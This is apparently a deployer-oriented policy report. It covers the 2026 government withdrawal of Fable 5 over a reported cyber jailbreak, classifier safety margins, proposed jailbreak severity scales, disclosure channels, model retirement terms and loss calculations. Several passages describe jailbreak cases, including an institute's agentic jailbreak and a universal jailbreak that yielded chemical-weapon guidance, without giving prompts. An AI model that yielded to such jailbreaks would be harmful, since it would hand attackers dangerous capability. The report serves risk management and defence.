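Officials relied mainly on the credibility of the source that reported the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the report came from a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

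Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026), and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI has since tested both the original and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong.

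CAISI's reported view doesn't necessarily contradict the order, because strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very capable model. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were not the same kind of threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Officials were therefore worried about what the underlying model might do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic's tests measured what this bypass had produced. Even if Anthropic was right about the bypass, officials could still have had reason to worry about the next one.

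They had some grounds for that worry. CNAS reports that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak unblocked too narrow a range of tasks to meet Anthropic's definition of "universal".

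A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios another explanation, saying the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. By this account, Anthropic's response mattered as much as the severity of the jailbreak.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because neither Amazon's prompts and success rates nor the government's evaluation is public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter to Anthropic, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to ask him for the technical evaluations, any comparison with other models and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited an evaluation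 of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). That wording does not show how much the new safeguards contributed to the decision.

### The safety margin and the new classifier

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- *Prohibited uses*, such as writing ransomware.
- *High-risk dual use*, such as developing exploits, which both attackers and professional testers do.
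- *Low-risk dual use*, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find.
- *Benign uses*, such as debugging and fixing simple vulnerabilities.

Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block the first two groups. Because classifiers make mistakes near their boundaries, the company sets them to also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. It calls this buffer the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

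When a classifier has a safety margin, an attack can get past it without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic calls such an attack a minor jailbreak, and puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in this class. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unblocks a whole range. A test that counted every bypass of the classifier would score all three as successes. The distinction is useful, but in June Anthropic, an interested party, decided which class Amazon's technique belonged to.

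Anthropic considered the bypass minor but trained a new classifier to stop it. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the company says the few replies that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic did not report in its announcement how many trials it ran or how well the classifier handles rewordings. As with Sangfor's repairs, blocking the reported technique is little evidence that the system will resist new ones.

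The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this hurts organisations that need help with security but will never qualify for Mythos 5. Anthropic's own categories partly support her, because they list fixing simple vulnerabilities as a benign use. By Anthropic's account, then, the new classifier made Fable 5 less useful for work the company would prefer to allow, in order to block a technique it considered low-risk.

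### What the changes mean for an application

| Change or condition | Effect on an application |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks the reported technique | Little direct benefit to most deployers, because the technique finds flaws in code and does not turn the application against its owner |
| It flags more harmless coding requests | More interruptions in coding and security tools, but probably very few in a museum guide |
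| Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 | Some answers come from a less capable model with different weaknesses |
| Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a condition since launch | The deployer must check that its promises to its own customers allow this |
| Cloud platforms restore access after Anthropic's own services | Deployers that reach the model through those platforms wait longer |

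Even a low rate of false flags can disrupt an agent that works through many steps. Suppose the classifier flags 1 per cent of the steps in ordinary programming work (an invented figure). A single question would rarely trigger it, but a 50-step job would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one flag if the flags were independent. In practice, they would probably cluster in code that deals with passwords, networks or permissions, so some projects would be flagged much more often than others.

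Opus 4.8 then handles the flagged step, and Anthropic notifies the user. Deployers should log these notices, because otherwise a drop in quality may look like a fault in their own product.

The deployer also has to test both models. Franco found Opus 4.8 easier to jailbreak for help with software exploits, so a request that Fable 5's classifier blocks may reach a model that is less capable but more likely to comply.

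Later models kept the same trade-off. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) says the company's generally available models still "block most cyber work". Security teams can apply for one of three access levels with less blocking. A deployer that builds security tools may need this approval before it can judge whether a Claude model suits its product, because tests on the ordinary endpoint would mostly measure the classifier.

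### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with partners including Amazon. CNAS had proposed its own criteria on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Each proposal has four axes, and the two sets overlap but don't match exactly.

| Question | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
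| What does the attacker gain? | *Capability gain*, compared with tools the attacker already has | *Unlocks*, from material already available to severe harm otherwise out of reach |
| How widely does the technique work? | *Breadth*, across targets and types of cyberattack | *Universality*, from one prompt to several unrelated domains |
| How much skill does using it take? | *Ease of weaponization* | *Diffusion*, in part |
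| Who can obtain it? | *Discoverability* | *Diffusion* |
| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate axis | *Depth*, from a single exchange to long agentic work |

CNAS's depth axis would help people who deploy agents, because a jailbreak that keeps working through a long programming job can pose very different risks from one that yields a single bad answer, as the Copilot experiment suggested. Anthropic's scale separates expertise in cyberattacks, which falls under capability gain, from expertise in prompting models, which falls under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak might help only novice hackers and still require an expert prompter.

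On Anthropic's scale, an assessor adds up the scores on the four axes and converts the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon or when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, but cannot lower it.

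Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the gain is zero because every security scanner already detects it, so the severity falls to CJS-0.

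This comparison makes sense when attackers can use the alternative, but it is less convincing when the alternative is another company's protected endpoint. Two providers with equally capable models could each call a jailbreak harmless by pointing to the other's model, even if both had safeguards against the behaviour it produced.

Going by Anthropic's test results, Amazon's technique would score CJS-0, however easy it was to find and use. An official who believed that the same request would reveal more on harder code would give it a higher score. With the scale, the two sides would have seen exactly what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed to test the request on harder code and publish the result.

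CNAS wants the government to do this testing. Under its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk, from a patch, through identity checks for users, to cutting off public access. Developers would no longer be the first to judge the risk. They often "contest severity" when outsiders report a problem, according to Gleave in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The proposal would also depend on officials explaining their judgements better than they did in June.

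Other companies have taken up the idea, at least in principle. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, proposed a rating system for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). The system resembles CVSS, the standard method for scoring software vulnerabilities, which was also the model for Anthropic's draft, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* An organisation can adjust a CVSS score for its own systems. Anthropic's draft has no such adjustment, so a deployer that sees a CJS-3 announcement still has to work out what the jailbreak could do in its own application.

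### Loss of service as a risk to deployers

None of these accounts mentions a victim of Amazon's technique, but at least one deployer says the shutdown harmed it. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain the competitive ground it was losing.

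Legion also called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A plaintiff has reason to stress its losses, and the model had been public for only three days when it was withdrawn. Legion could presumably have gone back to an older Claude model, with some loss of quality. Its claim shows how a withdrawal can harm a deployer, but it is poor evidence of how much deployers lost overall, and there is no public figure for that total.

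Still, the response probably harmed a company like Legion more than the jailbreak did. A legal drafting tool isn't directly harmed when someone elsewhere uses Fable 5 to find bugs in software. The order might have protected third parties, but nobody can check this now, because the absence of known attacks could mean either that the technique was harmless or that the shutdown came in time. The shutdown also interrupted safety work, because the UK AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating.

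Deployers could not have predicted the withdrawal from a good jailbreak score. The government took no action against two rival models that were much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 in FAR.AI's July tests (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). The officials' comments suggest that the model's capability mattered more than how often attacks on it succeeded. Politics may also have played a part, since Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over the military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. A single case can't separate these causes or show how often a deployer should expect a withdrawal.

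The government has not ruled out further withdrawals. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Sudden withdrawals may become rarer if the government gets involved before release. Mayer Brown noted that on 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A delayed release disrupts deployers less than a withdrawal, because no application depends on the model yet.

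Deployers can prepare for a withdrawal by keeping a substitute model ready. An older Claude model would have worked in June, and a model from another provider would also have covered a failure that affected all of Anthropic's services. Pinning a version of Fable 5 or buying it through a cloud platform would not have helped, because Anthropic had suspended the model everywhere.

Whether a substitute is worth its cost depends on the application. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an application loses $10,000 a day without its model and $1,000 a day on a substitute. An 18-day outage would cost $180,000 without the substitute and $18,000 with it, a saving of $162,000. If keeping the substitute ready costs $10,000 a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of such an outage is above about 6 per cent. Shorter, more ordinary outages would add to the benefit.

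The deployer has to test the substitute model's resistance to jailbreaks in advance, because in June access ended less than five hours after the written order.

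## Provider update schedules compared with an organisation's risk tolerance

The government order that kept Claude Fable 5 offline for about 19 days was exceptional, but providers routinely retire models, and many applications will still be in use after their original model is gone. A provider's retirement terms determine how long a deployer can keep a version it has tested and how much time it has to test the next one. How quickly the provider makes repairs determines how long a new jailbreak stays usable. Providers publish detailed retirement terms but commit to very little on repairs.

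### How long a pinned version lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants such as its coding models. Previews may get only two weeks. OpenAI can retire models sooner if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also gives each current model a tentative earliest retirement date, normally a year after release.

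Google has several sets of terms. For the Gemini API, its main service for developers, Google promises two weeks' notice for previews and for changes to names ending in "latest", which always point to the newest release. It says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells other companies' models through its Bedrock service. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models launched since 7 September 2026 get six months' notice and the rest get 45 days. Models launched earlier stay available for at least 12 months, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

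| Source of the model | How long a version lasts | Notice before retirement | Can safeguards change while the version stays the same? | Deadline for fixing jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No general minimum; GPT-5 gets 16 months | 6 months, 3 months or about 2 weeks | Terms don't rule it out | None in the retirement terms |
| Anthropic | Normally at least a year | 60 days | Yes, as with Fable 5 | None in the retirement terms |
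| Google (Gemini API) | No general minimum; Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted 8 weeks | 2 weeks for previews; no stated minimum for stable models | Terms don't rule it out | None in the retirement terms |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Depends on the model | 6 months or 45 days for most new models | Terms don't rule it out | None in the retirement terms |
| Open-weight model on the deployer's own machines | As long as the deployer keeps it | Not applicable | Only if the deployer changes them | None; the deployer must install any fix |

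Providers do not always give as much notice as these terms suggest. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027. These appear to be generally available models, which should get six months' notice, but they got three. A user on the OpenAI community forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI's list doesn't give a reason for the shorter notice, though the oldest of these versions will have lasted about two and a half years.

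Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period but has rarely exceeded it by much. Its six retirement announcements between December 2025 and November 2026 gave 60 to 62 days' notice, whereas two announcements in the first half of 2025 gave about six months.

The model versions available for the shortest time were Google's. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older Gemini 3.6 Flash stayed available, so a version's age is a poor guide to when it will be withdrawn. Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October as Google's most capable model, will be available for nine weeks. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, shows that on 1 December Google gave two weeks' notice that it would redirect requests for Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon.

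When Anthropic or AWS retires a model, requests to it fail and the deployer notices at once, but when Google reroutes requests, the application keeps working on a model that the deployer may never have tested. A museum would probably prefer an untested model to a guide that stops working. A bank whose assistant can move money might prefer the failure, because nobody has checked how the new model behaves under attack with the bank's own prompt and tools.

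Update schedules can also differ between platforms that offer the same model. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model on 16 November, more than five weeks after the Gemini API had stopped serving it. Two applications could therefore request the same model by name and get different ones. In the Gemini API, "stable" describes a model that usually stays the same, but in Google Cloud's *Answer generation model versions and lifecycle for the Answer API (Legacy)* it is a setting that points to different models over time.

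Resellers also set their own retirement dates for models. Anthropic warns that Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its service do this, and advises cloud customers not to rely on an email from Anthropic for notice. AWS applies its own terms to most models, but GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's.

Under the AWS terms, once a model enters its notice period, customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. A substitute model kept for emergencies normally sits idle, so the deployer should send it some requests at least every two weeks. Those requests can also serve as a small test.

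### What can change under the same name

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the model behind each model ID stays the same for as long as the ID exists. This guarantee does not cover the convenience aliases that Anthropic accepts for some earlier models. It also covers only the model, whereas a deployer's users interact with the whole endpoint.

Fable 5 returned in July under the same name but with a new classifier, so a deployer that had pinned it in June was now calling an endpoint it had not tested. Anthropic still counts the model's minimum lifetime from the original release.

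That change made the news, but a deployer might not hear about a smaller adjustment to a classifier, and could detect it only by tracking how often the endpoint blocks or refuses requests. A sudden rise in blocks or refusals among harmless requests would suggest a stricter classifier. A fall would be more worrying because the classifier might have become more lenient, although it could also mean that the provider had corrected some false alarms.

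It is also unclear how long an older version keeps getting such adjustments. Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that no longer receives updates, but does not say whether this includes updates to the model's classifiers. No Claude model was classed as legacy in early December 2026, but a deployer planning to stay on an old version as long as possible should ask Anthropic about this.

Providers can also make tests harder to compare by changing a model's settings. In an API version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which testers use to reduce randomness in a model's replies. Google deprecated the same setting in July. Two runs of the same test can now differ more by chance, so testers need more attempts to detect a real change.

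Deployers that fine-tuned an OpenAI model face a harder change. OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions when it retires the base model, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining self-serve customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs. A company that uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January. If it hasn't fine-tuned a replacement by then, it will have to move to a model that behaves differently in ordinary use and under attack.

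### Pinning compared with automatic updates

A provider can respond to a new jailbreak by changing a classifier on the endpoint or by training the next version of the model to resist the attack. Whether the fix reaches an application depends on how the deployer gets its model.

| How the deployer gets the model | Fix through a classifier | Fix through training | Changes the deployer hasn't tested |
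|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version on a provider's endpoint | Arrives automatically | Arrives when the deployer switches | In the safeguards only |
| "Latest" name on a provider's endpoint | Arrives automatically | Arrives with the next version | In the model and the safeguards |
| Downloaded open-weight model | The deployer must add its own | The deployer must download a new version, if one exists | None |

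Pinning a model version preserves the behaviour the deployer tested, including any weakness the provider has since fixed through training. Automatic updates bring those fixes sooner, along with every other change. A new version can resist a reported attack but be weaker than the old one against others, as Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 suggests.

The dilemma is hardest with open-weight models. The deployer can keep exactly the same model for ten years, and so can anyone who wants to study its weaknesses. An update may also be released under a new name. According to Google Cloud, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash appeared on its platform in October 2026, and a dated update followed in November as a separate model. An application that kept requesting the October model would not have received the update. Google Cloud's announcement lists better reasoning, coding, agentic and visual performance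 but does not mention safety, so a deployer could not assume that switching to the update would block any particular jailbreak.

A deployer on a commercial endpoint can reduce the risk of running an untested model by pinning the version that customers use and testing each new one as soon as it comes out. Waiting for a retirement notice leaves less time for testing. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, five weeks before it was due to replace Argon, but announced the replacement only two weeks ahead. If a full test takes three weeks, a deployer that started when Carbon came out would finish two weeks before the switch, while one that waited for the notice would run Carbon for a week before finishing the test.

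A deployer's test of a new model has to include jailbreak attempts. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare outputs, latency and cost. This is a sensible way to check that a product still works, but representative requests contain few jailbreaks, so the comparison could miss a large loss of resistance. Deployers should also keep their own copies of their tests. OpenAI scheduled its own evaluation tools to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who used them would have to move their tests elsewhere.

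### How jailbreaks reach providers

A provider can't start fixing a jailbreak it doesn't know about. In August 2026 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

To report a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company grades the report by criteria the researcher can't see, and the researcher may not publish the finding without the company's consent. The agreements also don't make clear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. Jailbreaks often transfer between models, so one provider could be defending against an attack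 that its competitors don't know about.

After the June shutdown, Anthropic set up a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers submit them through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, as SecurityBrief UK reported. Anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants can also report the same technique to other companies, and they can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel covers only one kind of misuse of one model.

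Other providers may not respond to a jailbreak report. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

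Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle such problems, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could report a single bad reply but could not describe a technique or track what happened next. They also dispute that fixes must take a long time, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

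Sangfor's repairs suggest that both sides are partly right, because each repair quickly blocked a known technique but did little against the next. A deployer losing money to a particular jailbreak needs the quick repair, and the slow work on the underlying problem is no reason to withhold it.

FAR.AI tests models for many frontier developers before release and has personal contacts at others. But Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that even when a report gets through, developers alone decide when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a particular finding. They suspect that fear of lawsuits makes some companies slower to respond, because a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is plausible, but an understaffed team could equally explain an unanswered email.

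One proposal is a third-party clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would accept reports all year, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and allow a reasonable period for repairs before publication. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process, though developers can choose whether to engage with it.

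The clearinghouse would also publish how long each model's provider takes to fix jailbreaks, the figure deployers most need for planning. The proposal doesn't specifically provide for warning deployers before a fix. Caution is reasonable because thousands of organisations can't keep a working jailbreak secret, but a warning needn't include the jailbreak itself. A shop would know enough to suspend automatic refunds if it were told that attackers can currently manipulate tool use on a given endpoint and that a fix is expected in ten days.

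### Calculating how long a deployer can wait

Suppose a provider learns of an attack 3 days after it appears and takes another 7 days to release a retrained version. A deployer that has pinned the old version then needs 10 days to test the new one and switch. The application is exposed for 20 days, and the deployer controls the last 10.

To judge whether 20 days is acceptable, the deployer can estimate its daily loss:

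expected loss per day = hostile attempts per day × success rate × loss per success

The organisation can find the longest window it can tolerate by dividing the total loss it will accept by this figure. The table uses invented figures and a limit of $2,000 per jailbreak.

| | Public refund assistant | Same assistant after a strong jailbreak spreads online | Internal drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
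| Hostile attempts per day | 20 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Success rate | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Loss per success | $400 | $400 | $50 |
| Expected loss per day | $400 | $20,000 | $0.25 |
| Tolerable window | 5 days | 2.4 hours | 8,000 days |

The drafting tool's owner could wait about 22 years for a fix, so there is no reason to rush an update. The shop can wait only 5 days before the expected loss from its refund assistant reaches the $2,000 limit. If the fix takes 20 days, the expected loss is $8,000. To stay within the limit over that time, the shop has to cut the daily loss by 75 per cent, to $100, without the provider's help.

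A limit of $100 on each automatic refund would achieve this if attackers had been taking $400 each time and didn't change their behaviour. But they might make four times as many claims. A limit on the total is safer. If an employee has to approve any further refunds once the assistant has paid out $100 in a day, 20 days of fraud can cost at most $2,000, however many people attack and however well the next jailbreak works. To avoid delaying honest customers, a busy shop might impose the limit only when it learns of an attack.

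That would be risky if the jailbreak became public before the shop heard about it. With 100 attempts a day and a success rate of 50 per cent, the assistant would use up its $2,000 in 2.4 hours. No repair schedule mentioned so far, including Sangfor's, is that fast, so an application that could lose this much needs some limit from the start.

The 5-day figure also relies on an average of one successful attack a day, and the actual number will vary. If successes occur independently, the shop has about a 38 per cent chance of six or more in five days, which would take the loss above $2,000. An organisation that treats $2,000 as a firm limit and wants to be 95 per cent sure of staying within it can accept a window of only about 2.6 days.

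The calculation also helps an organisation choose between switching at once and testing first. If the refund assistant stays on the old version for ten days of testing, the jailbreak costs $4,000. Switching at once avoids that loss, but the new version may have a weakness of its own. Suppose such a weakness would cost $800 a day for the ten days until the tests revealed it, or $8,000 in total. Switching at once is cheaper on average if the chance of such a weakness is below 50 per cent. For the drafting tool, the jailbreak would cost $2.50 over ten days of testing, so the organisation should always test first.

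Deployers can estimate the number of attempts from their logs and the success rate from tests of their own application. Either estimate may be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would make the tolerable window wrong by the same factor. The loss per success should include more than the refund, because a provider that detects abuse may act against the whole application, not just the user responsible. Since November 2026, Google Cloud has let deployers attach an anonymous label to each user's Gemini requests, partly so that it can avoid enforcement against an entire project.

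A limit for each jailbreak also doesn't account for how many will occur. If the refund assistant is jailbroken six times in a year and each jailbreak costs $2,000, the annual loss is $12,000. An organisation with an annual tolerance has to divide it by the number of jailbreaks it expects that year to set the limit for each one.

### When an average is the wrong measure

Expected loss is a useful measure for harms that are small and frequent enough to average out. Suppose instead that an application has a one-in-a-million chance each day of contributing to a disaster costing $1 billion. The expected loss is $1,000 a day, so by this measure the application is only two and a half times as dangerous as the refund assistant. But its owner would probably lose nothing for decades, and if the disaster happened, would go bankrupt and leave most of the victims without compensation. Money would also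 be a poor measure of the harm if people died.

An organisation needs a ceiling on the probability that its application contributes to a disaster, for example 1 in 10,000 a year. When the daily chance is small, the chance over a longer period is roughly the daily chance multiplied by the number of days. A daily chance of one in a million therefore gives about 1 in 2,700 over a year, which is already above that ceiling. If a new jailbreak raised the daily chance to 1 in 100,000, the application would reach the annual ceiling in ten days.

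Testing can't show that an application's risk of disaster is below a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year. With 20 hostile attempts a day, or 7,300 a year, each attempt would need less than about a 1 in 73 million chance of leading to disaster. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 220 million independent trials without a failure to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. The deployer therefore has to rely on measures that still work when a jailbreak succeeds, such as keeping the dangerous tool or data out of the application.

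### What laws and standards require

None of the main American and European rules sets a fixed deadline for providers to fix a jailbreak. Their fixed deadlines are mostly for reporting serious incidents to a government.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | None | People and organisations involved or affected |
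| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary; first draft published in December 2025 | None | Left to each organisation |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way of meeting legal duties | 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Correct a breach of the rules immediately | Authorities and, where applicable, deployers |
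| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days to report a critical safety incident | State government |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours to report a critical safety incident | State government |

Under NIST's framework, organisations should monitor the pre-trained models they build on, plan for failures in other companies' systems and tell those affected about incidents. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Both describe what an organisation should achieve, but the organisation decides how quickly. A calculation like the one for the refund assistant is one way to decide.

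The EU's code sets reporting deadlines by severity. Signatories that provide the most capable models have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. In a separate part of the code, signatories commit to documenting their models' abilities and limits for companies that build on them. The documentation can help a deployer choose a model, but it isn't a system for warning about new attacks.

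The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, come closest to what a deployer needs. A company that supplies a high-risk system and finds that it breaks the rules must immediately correct it, withdraw it or switch it off, and inform the organisations that use it. This might help a recruiter whose CV-scoring tool obeys hidden instructions. But the duty falls on the tool's supplier, which may have built it on another company's model and be waiting for that company to fix the model. The duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

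The American state laws address much larger harms than a fraudulent refund. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's law will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A jailbreak that let customers of one shop claim false refunds would not meet California's definition, even if it worked on every application using the same endpoint.

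Neither state's incident-reporting rule requires the provider to tell deployers. Even if California's did, a report on the fifteenth day would come ten days after the refund assistant reached its limit. New York's 72-hour deadline would fit within the 5-day window but leave only two days for a repair. A deployer that wants earlier warning has to negotiate for it in its contract, and a small company buying access on standard terms will rarely have the bargaining power to get it.
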